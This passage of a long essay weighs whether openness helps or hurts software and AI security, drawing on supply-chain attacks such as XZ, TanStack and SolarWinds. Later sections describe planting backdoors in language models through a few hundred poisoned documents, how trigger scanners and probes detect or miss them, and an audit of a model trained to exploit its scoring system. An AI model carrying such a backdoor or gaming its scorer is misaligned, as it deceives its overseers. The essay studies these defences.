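A second reviewer can catch malicious code that the first one misses, but XZ had two maintainers in 2024, and one of them was the attacker. Even if Tan had needed Collin's approval for every change to the source code, Collin might well have approved sample files that nobody could read, and the script that activated the backdoor wasn't in the source code. The axios attackers avoided review by publishing straight to npm. A second person helps only if publishing also requires their approval, which is a form of threshold approval.

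Several registries now also offer short-lived publishing credentials. A maintainer who uses a permanent password or token has to store it somewhere, and malware can copy it. With the short-lived kind, which npm calls trusted publishing, the project's automated build service requests a new credential for each release. The registry also attaches a provenance record showing where the service built the package and from which source code. After the attack, Saayman said he would adopt this system. Socket's chief executive, Feross Aboukhadijeh, doubted that it would have helped, because attackers who control a maintainer's computer can act as the maintainer.

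An attack in September supports him. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that someone used a maintainer's account to alter the release process of a package called dforge-mcp, so that any new code in the main branch triggered a release. The attacker never needed a publishing password, and the malicious version had a valid provenance record, which correctly named the attacker's change as its source. In August, attackers had published ten malicious versions of another package, all with valid provenance, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026). Short-lived credentials still prevent simple password theft and leave a public record for investigators. In the dforge-mcp case, an alert about the first change to the release process would have come 14 minutes before the attacker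 could publish automatically.

Users can protect themselves without help from maintainers by waiting before they install a new version. OpenAI blamed its exposure partly on the lack of such a delay. The malicious axios versions were live for about three hours, and the working malicious version of dforge-mcp was the latest for 36 minutes, so waiting a day would have avoided both. A one-day wait would not have avoided the backdoor in XZ 5.6.0, which stayed hidden for 34 days. Debian protected most of its users from it by keeping new software in test versions for months before moving it to the stable one.

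Waiting also delays real security fixes. Users can make exceptions for urgent ones, but attackers can then describe a malicious version as an urgent fix, as the accounts that pressed Debian to adopt XZ 5.6.1 did. If everybody waited, fewer people would run new versions early enough to notice problems. Automatic scanners can inspect a package as soon as it appears, which is probably enough to catch crude malware. But the XZ backdoor got past the automated tests, and Freund found it because he was using a version of Debian that already included it.

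## Would outsiders notice if the developer had been compromised?

Freund found the XZ backdoor even though one of the project's two maintainers had planted it. Advocates of openness hope outsiders could do the same for AI. If spies or a dishonest executive tampered with a model, the developer might not notice, or might notice and say nothing. People outside the company could still warn everyone if they had enough material to find the tampering and someone looked.

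### Secret keys and public designs

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy learns how it works, a principle cryptographers still follow. The cipher's security should depend only on the key, a secret that its users can easily change. An army can replace a stolen key within days but may need years to replace a whole design.

Kerckhoffs did not claim that publishing a design makes it secure, or that anyone will check it. His principle lets a designer keep the design private as an extra obstacle, as long as the system's security doesn't depend on the secrecy. The US government classified the Clipper chip's cipher, for example, but Blaze still found a way around its spare-key system by experimenting with a device.

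The principle implies that a company's defences should hold even if a thief knows exactly how they work. It doesn't settle whether the company should publish its weights, because the weights are what those defences protect.

### Who gains from an open design

Publishing source code helps people who want to fix a program's flaws and those who want to exploit them. In 2002 the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson proved that, under idealised assumptions, it helps both equally. He explains the result in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*.

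Testers find a program's most obvious flaws first, so the remaining ones take longer to find. After *t* hours of testing and repair, the chance that another hour of testing will reveal a flaw is about *K*/*t*, where *K* depends on the initial quality of the code. Suppose the developer hides the source code, which makes every flaw λ times harder to find. This slows attackers, but it also slowed the testers, so *t* hours of testing removed only as many flaws as *t*/λ hours would have with the source. Someone with the source would therefore find flaws at a rate of λ*K*/*t*. An attacker without it works at 1/λ of that rate, or *K*/*t*, the same as if the source had been open all along.

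Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature software. With λ at 4, *K* at 1 and 10,000 hours of testing, the formula gives these results:

| Program | Attacker's average time to find a flaw |
|---|---|
| Open, tested with the source | 10,000 hours |
| Closed, tested without the source | 10,000 hours |
| Closed, but the attacker has stolen the source | 2,500 hours |

The last row follows from Anderson's formula, although he doesn't discuss theft. If a closed program's source is stolen, its users are worse off than users of an open program, because the thief can search the source for flaws that outside testers never had a good chance to find. The developer's own staff do test with the source, but Anderson expects the much larger number of outside testers to matter more.

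Anderson's proof assumes that a program has many independent flaws, that people find them at random and that developers fix them immediately. Real software often breaks these assumptions, which can favour either side. When a researcher publishes a new kind of attack, attackers can quickly search open code for places where it works, while users may take months to install a fix. Attackers also need only one flaw. Anderson imagines a program with a million flaws, each taking a billion hours to find on average. An attacker will find one of them in about 1,000 hours, but a defender who spends a million hours looking has only a 0.1% chance of having already found that flaw.

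Developers sometimes have a reason to leave a flaw alone, which is an argument for openness, because outsiders with the source can publish a repair themselves. Anderson's team often saw companies keep quiet about flaws until bad publicity forced them to act. Anderson also reports that the US government wanted to hear about flaws in some products first, so that its agencies could exploit them for a while.

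A deliberate backdoor fits Anderson's assumptions even less well. Whoever planted it already knows where it is, so publishing the code saves them no time and gives everyone else a better chance of finding it. Openness therefore helps more against a treacherous insider than against accidental flaws. But the insider will hide the backdoor where people seldom look.

Peter Swire, an American law professor, proposed a more general test in 2004. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises his paper, which asks how much a disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. The answers give four cases:

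| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military secrecy | Information sharing |

Swire argues that secrecy works best against a first attack. An army that walks into a hidden minefield may not get a second chance, but a hacker can attack a copy of a program thousands of times at almost no cost and learn from each failure. The security researcher Dave Aitel (2004) went further, arguing on a mailing list that attackers can run any program as often as they need. Swire replied that they can't always do so when the program runs on somebody else's system.

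A closed AI model runs on its provider's system, so the provider can notice suspicious requests and close the accounts that send them. Secrecy therefore protects the model better than it would protect a downloaded program. But the provider can also shut out an honest investigator.

Swire thinks disclosure helps most when a technology has many independent users, nobody can warn only the friendly ones, and nobody can order them all to install a fix. All three conditions were true of XZ. However, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compared fully disclosed flaws with flaws disclosed in a limited way, and found that full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets.

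### How long flaws survive in public code

OpenBSD is a free operating system whose developers have long prioritized security. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) traced 140 of its security flaws, reported between May 1998 and November 2005, to the versions that introduced them. Of these, 87 were already in the first version studied. It took at least 2.6 years for half of those 87 to be reported. The true median time is probably longer, because the study couldn't count flaws that nobody had found.

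Reports of these older flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. A statistical model suggested that people had found about two-thirds of the original flaws by the end. Ozment and Schechter could not measure how hard anyone was looking, so part of the decline might be due to people searching less. In an earlier study of other systems, *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla could not rule out that people kept finding flaws at a constant rate.

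Later evidence mostly supports the more hopeful view. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues followed OpenBSD until 2020 and also studied 1,630 flaws in the Firefox web browser. Both programs became less vulnerable with age. Firefox's flaws lasted for less time on average, and Shi and colleagues suggest that its much larger community of developers may be one reason. But neither study of OpenBSD compares open and closed versions of the same program, the comparison Anderson thought would be most interesting.

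Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that accepts ordinary internet connections. When one computer sends data to another, the receiver reports which parts have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD checked the end of each reported range but not the start. An attacker could report a start so far outside the valid values that the arithmetic overflowed, which made OpenBSD delete the only gap on its list and then try to add to the deleted entry.

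The faulty code had been open for anyone to read since 1998. Mythos Preview found it during about a thousand runs, which cost less than $20,000 in total and turned up several dozen other problems.

### AI finds flaws faster than maintainers fix them

Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws that its models have found in open-source software. On 2 November 2026 it stood as follows:

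| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Some of the rest may be false alarms, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check. In May, Anthropic said that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Companies using a Claude model on their own code had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They worked faster largely because they didn't have to wait for volunteers.

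Outsiders have questioned these figures. In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that the company asked people to trust it without giving details. Nearly five months into the project, Garrity (2026) compared the company's dashboard with its own public ledger in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. The dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, but the ledger listed 202. Among the flaws whose ratings he could compare, Claude had rated 91.5% as critical or high in severity, while maintainers had rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity works for a company that sells information about software flaws. Despite the discrepancies, he considers AI very useful for finding them.

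Even if the true number of serious flaws is half what Anthropic reports, the backlog is a problem for open projects. Attackers with a similar model can search the same public code while many of the flaws are still there, whereas Anderson assumed that developers fix flaws as soon as someone finds them. Closing the source offers less protection than it used to, because Mythos Preview can also work out how closed programs operate from the copies that customers install. In Anderson's terms, AI is reducing λ, except for programs that never leave the company's servers.

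AI should also help people look for deliberate tampering, because it can read every change to a project, including the dull test scripts that people skip. But Anthropic's figures cover flaws in general and do not measure how well its models find planted ones. A clever saboteur would also make a backdoor look like an ordinary mistake, so someone who found it might fix it without suspecting the developer.

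### Checking that a program matches its source

People can inspect source code carefully and still install software that doesn't match it. In 2020, hackers working for Russian intelligence altered the build system of SolarWinds, an American software company, so that it inserted a backdoor whenever it built the company's network-management program. The stored source code stayed clean. SolarWinds signed the altered updates with its own key, and as many as 18,000 customers installed them. The company didn't notice for months. FireEye, a security firm and SolarWinds customer, discovered the backdoor in December while investigating a break-in to its own network.

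Reproducible builds are a defence against this kind of attack. The developer publishes the source code and the exact versions of the tools that turn it into a program, and removes anything that would make two builds differ, such as the build date or the order in which the computer reads the files. Independent people then build the program on their own machines and calculate its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the file changes. If their hash differs from the official program's, somebody's machine or tools altered the program. Debian's volunteers have worked on reproducible builds since 2013, and the Tor Project also uses them for its privacy browser.

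One honest rebuilder is enough to raise the alarm, but all the rebuilders might use the same corrupted tool. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described how a compiler could add a backdoor to the programs it builds, including new versions of itself, without leaving any trace in their source code.

Reproducible builds let outsiders check that a program came from a particular source, but people still have to judge whether that source is safe. That check could have exposed the SolarWinds attack if outsiders had been able to see the source. It would not have caught the XZ backdoor by itself, because anyone who rebuilt XZ from the official archive would have got the same backdoored program. Someone would also have had to compare the archive with the project's public source code.

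### Why weights are harder to check

Hashes can also help detect tampering with model weights. If a compromised provider hosted the model itself, it could give one customer an altered version, and nobody outside the company could compare it with the normal one. If the provider tried this with a downloadable model, the victim's file would have a different hash from everyone else's. But comparing hashes wouldn't reveal a backdoor in the version everyone downloads.

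Reading the weights won't reveal a planted behaviour, because it may be spread across millions of numbers that also affect other behaviour. In *Why the security monopoly model doesn't work for AI*, sarahbmyers points out that people can't reliably predict what a model will do even with its training data and code, although she still considers having these much better than a closed model.

The developer may not know about the backdoor either. Models learn from large amounts of text, much of it from public websites that anyone can edit. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how much of this text an attacker would need to control to plant one. The researchers came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

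Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The researchers wanted the models to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise.

A hundred poisoned documents did not work, but 250 worked at every model size. The effect was no weaker in the largest models, although they trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest and the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data. In a smaller experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a finished model so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data.

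A complicated backdoor in a frontier model might need many more documents, because producing gibberish is a simple behaviour and the largest model tested was about 200 times smaller than Kimi K3. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Still, 250 web pages are so easy to produce that the attack would remain practical even if a frontier model needed a hundred times as many.

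Publishing the training data would give outsiders a chance to find the poisoned documents, but reading random samples would be unlikely to turn one up. If the documents in the largest training set averaged 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), there would be about 260 million of them, and roughly one in a million would be poisoned. Someone who read 10,000 documents at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing a poisoned one. A program that searched for recurring strange phrases would probably catch crude gibberish, but it would have more trouble with 250 well-written articles praising the same politician.

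### Looking for a backdoor

Someone without the weights can only send requests and read the answers. If the trigger were a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there would be 125 trillion possibilities. Trying them all at a million requests per second would take about four years, and the provider would notice.

People who have the weights can use better methods. Microsoft's scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack*, relies on models' tendency to memorise some of their poisoned training examples. It lets a model generate text freely, looks for fragments that keep recurring, and tests which of them produce the unusual patterns that a trigger would. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner identified 36 of 41 models whose backdoor always produced the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. But a scanner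 that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still pass all 13 about a quarter of the time. When the backdoor made a model write insecure code, which can take many forms, the scanner found a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models.

The scanner may do worse if the trigger is a topic or tone instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responded to people who sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the researchers had the model generate was related to the backdoor. The researchers' method ranked that text second, but it was a simple question about a book title and would not have set off the backdoor.

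Researchers can sometimes find a backdoor's trigger without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, calculated a statistic from the weights of small models retrained to contain a backdoor. In all 14 ordinary cases, the highest-ranked word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary was part of the trigger. Khilar then tried eight models trained to defeat the test. Their weights still contained signs of the trigger, but it no longer ranked first overall. The test doesn't yet meet Kerckhoffs's standard, because it fails against an attacker who knows how it works.

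These methods also tend to look for something unusual inside the model, but a backdoor may not leave anything unusual. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studied models whose makers had planted harmless triggers during original training. The triggers appeared to work through the same internal machinery that the models use for ordinary language. If this is typical, methods that work on retrained models could miss backdoors present from the start.

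Users who run a model themselves can also try to catch a backdoor as it activates by training a probe, a simple detector that monitors the model's internal calculations. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that probes scored above 99%, on a scale where guessing scores 50%, in experiments on models that researchers had trained to misbehave on a trigger. The probes worked without knowledge of the trigger. Customers of a closed service can't install a probe because they don't have access to the model's internal calculations.

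A model with a secret loyalty may have no trigger phrase and might instead favour one person whenever something important was at stake. The closest public test is an exercise that Anthropic described in March 2025. The company trained a model to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting errors in the automated system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three discovered the goal. The fourth team could only send the model requests and failed to find the goal.

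This is encouraging for openness, but four teams is a small sample. The successful teams knew there was something to find. They also had the training data, which most open-weight releases leave out, so the exercise doesn't show how well they would have done with the weights alone.

Publishing the weights also preserves evidence of a backdoor, an advantage that follows from Swire's point about first attacks. An attacker can't change the copies that people have already downloaded, and investigators can keep testing those copies for years, so the attacker has to hide the backdoor from methods that haven't been invented yet. If the model were closed, a compromised developer could replace it and delete the evidence.

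### What a developer would have to publish

Outsiders can check more of a model's origin if the developer publishes more of what went into it:

| Published | What outsiders can check | What they still can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Hash and weights | Everyone has the same file, and known tests find no backdoor | Where the weights came from |
| Training data as well | The data contain no obvious poison | That these data produced these weights |
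| Code, settings, data order and checkpoints as well | Rerunning part of the training gives the same result | That the data contain no subtle poison |

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model partway through training. The makers of Pythia, a family of open models, published many checkpoints, along with their code and the optimizer states, which record how the training program was adjusting the weights at each point. Souly and colleagues used these to restart Pythia's training halfway through and test the effect of adding poisoned documents. An auditor could use the same material to check the developer's account of the training, by resuming from one checkpoint and seeing whether the published data produce the next.

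The auditor wouldn't need to repeat the whole training run. Suppose a developer trained a model in 142,000 steps, about as many as Pythia took, and saved a checkpoint every 1,000. Suppose also that someone secretly added 250 poisoned documents at random points and left them out of the published data. Rerunning one stretch between checkpoints would repeat about 0.7% of the training and have an 83% chance of covering at least one of the missing documents. For a model that cost $500 million to train, this might cost about $3.5 million, which a government could easily afford.

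An auditor who reran the training on the published data would find it hard to tell whether a document was missing. Chips that work in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, which produces tiny rounding errors that grow as training continues. These errors could hide the effect of one missing document unless the developer had made the training exactly repeatable and the auditor used the same kind of chips. If the poisoned documents were in the published data, even a perfect rerun would reproduce the backdoor.

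The developer would also have to publish the data and settings for the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, because an attacker could add a backdoor at that stage. Anyone who modified the model afterwards would have to do the same for their changes. Casper and colleagues warn that open-weight models often pass through many hands, giving each person a chance to insert a backdoor. Even if the original model is well documented, someone who downloads a stranger's improved version has no assurance about the improvements.

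Few companies will publish all this voluntarily, because training data can reveal their methods to rivals and invite lawsuits. In 2023 a Danish anti-piracy group had copies of Pythia's training data taken offline because they included pirated books. A developer could publish a hash of each document instead of the text. This would prevent it from quietly changing the list later, but outsiders could not search the documents for poison.

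## How can openness weaken the security of the organisation that practises it?

Outsiders need to see a developer's work to check it, and some will use what they see to attack the developer. Many open projects also run code that strangers send them. People used to sharing their work may tell colleagues more than those colleagues need to know.

### A stranger's code in the build system

Most open-source projects keep their code on the website GitHub, where anyone can propose a change by submitting a "pull request". Many projects automatically build and test each proposal before a maintainer reads it, which means running a stranger's code on a machine the project uses. This is fairly safe as long as the code cannot affect the system that publishes official versions.

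TanStack, a collection of popular JavaScript packages for building websites, had not kept the automated jobs that handle outsiders' code separate from the job that publishes its official versions. TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026) describes how an attacker exploited this on 11 May 2026. GitHub normally waits for a maintainer's approval before it runs automated jobs for a new contributor. But TanStack had a job that measured how each proposed change would affect the size of its packages, and it had set up that job in a way that skips the approval. The programmer who wrote the job knew that it would handle untrusted code and tried to give it read-only access to the project. It could still write to a cache, a store of downloaded components that automated jobs reuse to save time, and the publishing job used the same cache.

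The attacker submitted a pull request containing a script that put altered components in the cache, under the label that the publishing job would look for next. Anyone could work out that label because TanStack's build instructions were public. Two minutes after the components were in place, the attacker edited the pull request so that it proposed no changes, then closed it, but the altered components stayed in the cache.

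Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer accepted a harmless fix from someone other than the attacker, and this started the publishing job. The job loaded the altered components, which searched the machine's memory for the short-lived credential that npm's trusted publishing provides. They used it to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages to npm in about six minutes. No maintainer had given away a password or approved the attacker's code.

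The malicious versions searched every computer that installed them for passwords and keys, and tried to infect any other packages the victim maintained. Outside researchers raised the alarm within about half an hour, before TanStack noticed. TanStack had to wait for npm's staff to deal with most of the malicious versions, because npm doesn't let maintainers delete a package that other packages depend on. TanStack considers itself lucky that the malware broke the project's tests, which made the attack easier to spot.

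Defenders could also read the public build instructions. Carta (2026) reports in *TanStack Compromised* that a tool from Carta's own security company had found the weakness weeks earlier and alerted the company's customers. TanStack admits that it had never audited these jobs, although programmers had known of the danger for years.

Other projects have made the same mistake. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises*, by a professional maintainer, classifies 18 cases by how the attacker first got in. Five were caused by automated jobs that handled strangers' input, and another five by fake messages that tricked maintainers into giving up their passwords. One victim was Ultralytics, which makes image-recognition models, and its attacker also used the cache to get from a pull request to the publishing system. The survey includes only cases its author could find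 and leaves out several kinds of attack, so the counts are rough.

A project can remove most of this danger without hiding its source code. It can test code changes proposed by outsiders on machines that share nothing with the publishing system, or refuse outside contributions. The makers of SQLite, one of the most widely used databases, publish all their source code but don't normally accept changes from outsiders.

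### Convincing impostors

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1* (2026). Within weeks, someone using the name Open-OSS put a fake version on Hugging Face.

HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the impostor copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's real documentation, but added an instruction to run a program that came with the model. This program displayed fake training results while it secretly fetched commands from the internet. On Windows, those commands installed software that stole saved passwords and cryptocurrency wallets and took screenshots.

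The fake reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, a security company, thinks these numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names in one of two patterns typical of automatically generated accounts. Hugging Face removed the fake, but nobody has published how many people ran it.

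Releasing the model made the fake more believable. People who want an open-weight model expect to download it, often from someone other than its developer, and may have to run a helper program to use it. Most users of a closed model open the provider's website and install nothing. But impostors copy closed products too. TrendAI's *Weaponizing Trust* (2026) describes a separate operation that had imitated more than 25 software brands since February.

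Such fakes mainly harm the people who download them. There is no sign that the fake Privacy Filter gave anyone access to OpenAI's own systems, although something similar could harm a developer if an employee installed it on a work computer. Developers can help users by publishing from one well-known account and storing weights in a format that can't contain a program. That format wouldn't have protected anyone who followed Open-OSS's instructions, because the malicious program was a separate file.

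### What source code gives away

Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, a program that lets the company's models edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer, on 31 March 2026. Anthropic distributes the program through npm in a compressed form that is hard for people to read. Zscaler (2026), a security company, explains that version 2.1.88 also included a file meant to help programmers trace errors back to the original code. The file pointed to an archive of the complete source, about 513,000 lines, on Anthropic's servers. A researcher posted the discovery online, and people made thousands of copies within hours.

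The leaked code showed how Claude Code decides whether to run a command, what standing instructions it gives the model, and more than 20 features that Anthropic had not yet released. It did not contain model weights or customer data. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic blamed human error in preparing the release and said the leak was not a security breach. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025.

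Anthropic tried to remove the copies by sending GitHub a copyright notice. GitHub took down about 8,100 repositories (stores of code), including legitimate copies of code that Anthropic had published on purpose, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic took down thousands of GitHub repos* (2026). The company called this an accident and reduced its request to one repository and 96 copies of it, according to PCMag's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*. The code remained easy to find. TrendAI reports that, within a day, criminals were also offering fake copies that contained malware. Zscaler found one near the top of Google's results for "leaked Claude Code".

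The leak probably made Claude Code somewhat easier to attack. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak* (2026) describes a flaw that could make the program ignore a user's rules for blocking commands. The security company Adversa AI found the flaw. The description of it quotes a programmer's comment from the source code, which suggests the researchers had read the leaked version. This resembles the worst case in Anderson's comparison, a closed program whose source attackers have obtained.

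Publishing such code isn't necessarily reckless, though. eWeek's *Anthropic Leaks Claude Code, a Literal Blueprint for AI Coding Agents* (2026) points out that OpenAI deliberately publishes the source of Codex CLI, its rival to Claude Code. A company that plans to publish can first remove unreleased features and details of its internal systems, which Anthropic had no chance to do before the leak, and outsiders can report flaws from the beginning.

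Rivals could also study how Claude Code gets good results from the models. VentureBeat's *Claude Code's source code appears to have leaked* (2026) called the leak "a strategic hemorrhage of intellectual property". This seems exaggerated, since OpenAI gives away comparable code and the leak didn't include Anthropic's models, which provide most of Claude Code's capability.

Publishing a model can also help attackers prepare, because they can practise on it before they approach a related closed system.

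### What colleagues tell one another

Researchers often work faster when they know what their colleagues have tried. But security staff would prefer each person to know only what their job requires, because an intruder who gets into one employee's account can then learn less.

In early 2023, a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology, and stole details about its design. The New York Times, which revealed the breach in July 2024, reported that the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives had told staff about the breach in April 2023 but did not tell the public, partly because the hacker had taken no customer data.

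AI laboratories have become more secretive since then. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, left out the model's size, hardware and training data, and gave competition and safety as reasons. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. In July 2025 the newspaper reported that OpenAI was limiting which employees could learn about sensitive projects. While the company was developing o1, staff had to check that a colleague was in the project's "tent" before discussing it in shared offices. These rules protect commercial secrets as well as security, and no public evidence shows how many thefts they have prevented.

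The TanStack attack allows a rough comparison of two organisations that installed the malicious packages. At OpenAI, the malware got onto two employees' computers and copied a limited number of credentials from repositories they could open, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026).

Grafana Labs, which makes open-source software for monitoring computer systems, lost much more. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) explains that the company replaced the credentials it believed the malware had taken, but missed one. Three days later, an attacker used that credential to start copying all of the company's repositories, then demanded a ransom for not publishing them. Grafana Labs refused to pay.

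The comparison isn't exact, because Grafana's attacker used an automated account, which may have needed wider access than an ordinary employee does. But the company evidently thought the account could reach too much, since it has now given automated jobs short-lived credentials with narrower permissions and begun to split its repositories into separate groups.

Openness also helped Grafana Labs, because most of its source code was already public and the threat to publish it was therefore weaker than it would have been against a closed company. But the attacker also had the private repositories, which held internal tools, some features of the company's paid service, and the names and email addresses of business contacts. During recovery, the company stopped all non-critical changes for about eight days and reviewed 2,300 past changes to one important repository.

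Strict secrecy rules that stop most employees from asking about a new model would help an executive who wanted to use it to seize power, as in Forethought's scenarios. Companies can avoid much of this conflict between security and oversight by restricting access to files more tightly than knowledge about projects. Employees can know that a model exists, and object to how their bosses use it, without being able to copy its weights.

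### Less money and time for security

If a developer gives away its best model, customers may stop paying for it and rivals may catch up. The developer would then have less money to spend on security. It would also have less time for it because, as Bostrom argued about safety work, a developer with a narrow lead can't pause without risking that lead.

Suppose a developer earns $2 billion a year and spends 2% of it, or $40 million, on security. If releasing a model openly cut its revenue by a quarter and it kept spending the same share, its security budget would fall to $30 million. The smaller budget might be acceptable if the released model was the main thing worth stealing. But if the developer also had a stronger closed model, it would have $10 million less to protect it, and keeping out the state agencies that RAND's top security levels are meant to stop is already very expensive.

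There is little direct evidence that releasing a model's weights leaves a developer with less money for security. Some developers that release weights, such as Meta, get most of their revenue from other businesses, so a release hardly affects what they can spend. In January 2025 security researchers found that DeepSeek, which publishes its models' weights, had left a database containing users' conversations and secret keys open to the internet. But DeepSeek had suddenly become popular, which may explain the lapse, and nobody has shown that openness left it short of money for security. Anthropic leaked Claude Code when its annualised revenue was $19 billion, according to VentureBeat, so a large income doesn't prevent simple mistakes. A good test would compare what similar developers spent on security before and after a release, but they rarely publish such figures.

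### Closed companies use open tools too

The axios attack had already shown that OpenAI depends on open-source packages. Six weeks later, the TanStack malware also reached the company through such packages, which could have happened even if OpenAI had never published anything.

This time, the affected repositories contained certificates for signing OpenAI's programs on Windows, Macs and phones. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates, or that the attackers had reached customer data or altered its software. It still replaced all the certificates and asked Mac users to update the programs by 12 June.

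After the axios attack, OpenAI had begun setting its computers to refuse newly published packages. It was doing this in stages, and the two employees' computers didn't have the new settings yet. OpenAI says the settings would have stopped those computers from downloading the malicious package.

A company that keeps its product closed doesn't have to test strangers' pull requests, so it avoids the attack that TanStack suffered. But it can still install a compromised package from a less careful project. Writing every component itself would be slow and expensive, and its own code would have flaws too. Buying closed components wouldn't solve the problem either. SolarWinds' software was closed, and its customers received malicious code in an official update.

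### Finished products and working systems

Some of these exposures come with publishing a finished product, while others arise or grow only when an organisation also opens its working systems:

| Exposure | Publishing a finished product | Opening the working systems too |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's code reaches the publishing system | Avoidable, if outsiders can't submit code | Possible, if tests and releases share machines or a cache |
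| Impostors | Fake copies look more believable | Fake messages to staff also look more believable |
| Attackers study the product | Easier | Easier, and they can start before release |
| Attackers learn about unreleased work | Only what the product reveals | Much more |
| Less revenue and a shorter lead | Possible | More likely, since rivals also see work in progress |
| Malicious components from other projects | As likely as at a closed company | As likely as at a closed company |

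Several of the worst incidents involved the systems developers use to build and store software. TanStack's attacker used its build system, and Grafana's attacker took private repositories outside its published software. Anthropic meant to publish only a compressed program, but the release included an extra file that led outsiders to the private archive behind it. A developer that wants to publish only a finished product therefore has to check which files it is releasing.

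Open-weight developers can release their work without accepting outside contributions more easily than most open-source projects can. Volunteers improve a program by sending in changes, so a project that depends on volunteers has to handle strangers' code. People who improve a model's weights usually publish their own version instead of asking the developer to adopt it. The developer can therefore release its weights without letting outsiders' code into the systems where it trains the next model.

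## Do many copies of one technology fail together?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, thousands of people can keep a copy, and no single break-in, bankruptcy or government order can take the model away from all of them. But every copy starts with the same flaws, and if one cause can disable them all, having more copies may add little protection.

### How a shared cause limits redundancy

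The nuclear industry led the study of this problem, because reactors rely on spare equipment that must not fail along with the original. In 1975 K. N. Fleming proposed the beta-factor model, which Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, call perhaps the most common approach across industries. It divides each unit's failures into two kinds. A share β comes from causes that disable every unit at once, and the remaining 1 − β strikes each unit independently. If each unit fails with probability *p* over some period, the chance that two units both fail is about

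β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

With *p* at 0.01 and β at 0.1, the figures in the earlier example of two closed providers, the result is about 0.0011, or eleven times what independent failures would give. With *n* units, the exponent changes from 2 to *n*, so the second term soon becomes negligible, but the first term stays the same:

| Copies | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if β is 0.1 |
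|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 1,000 |

Adding copies cannot push the risk below β*p*. Reducing β works much better. Two copies with a β of 0.01 would both fail about once in 5,000 periods, a fifth as often as a thousand copies with a β of 0.1 would all fail.

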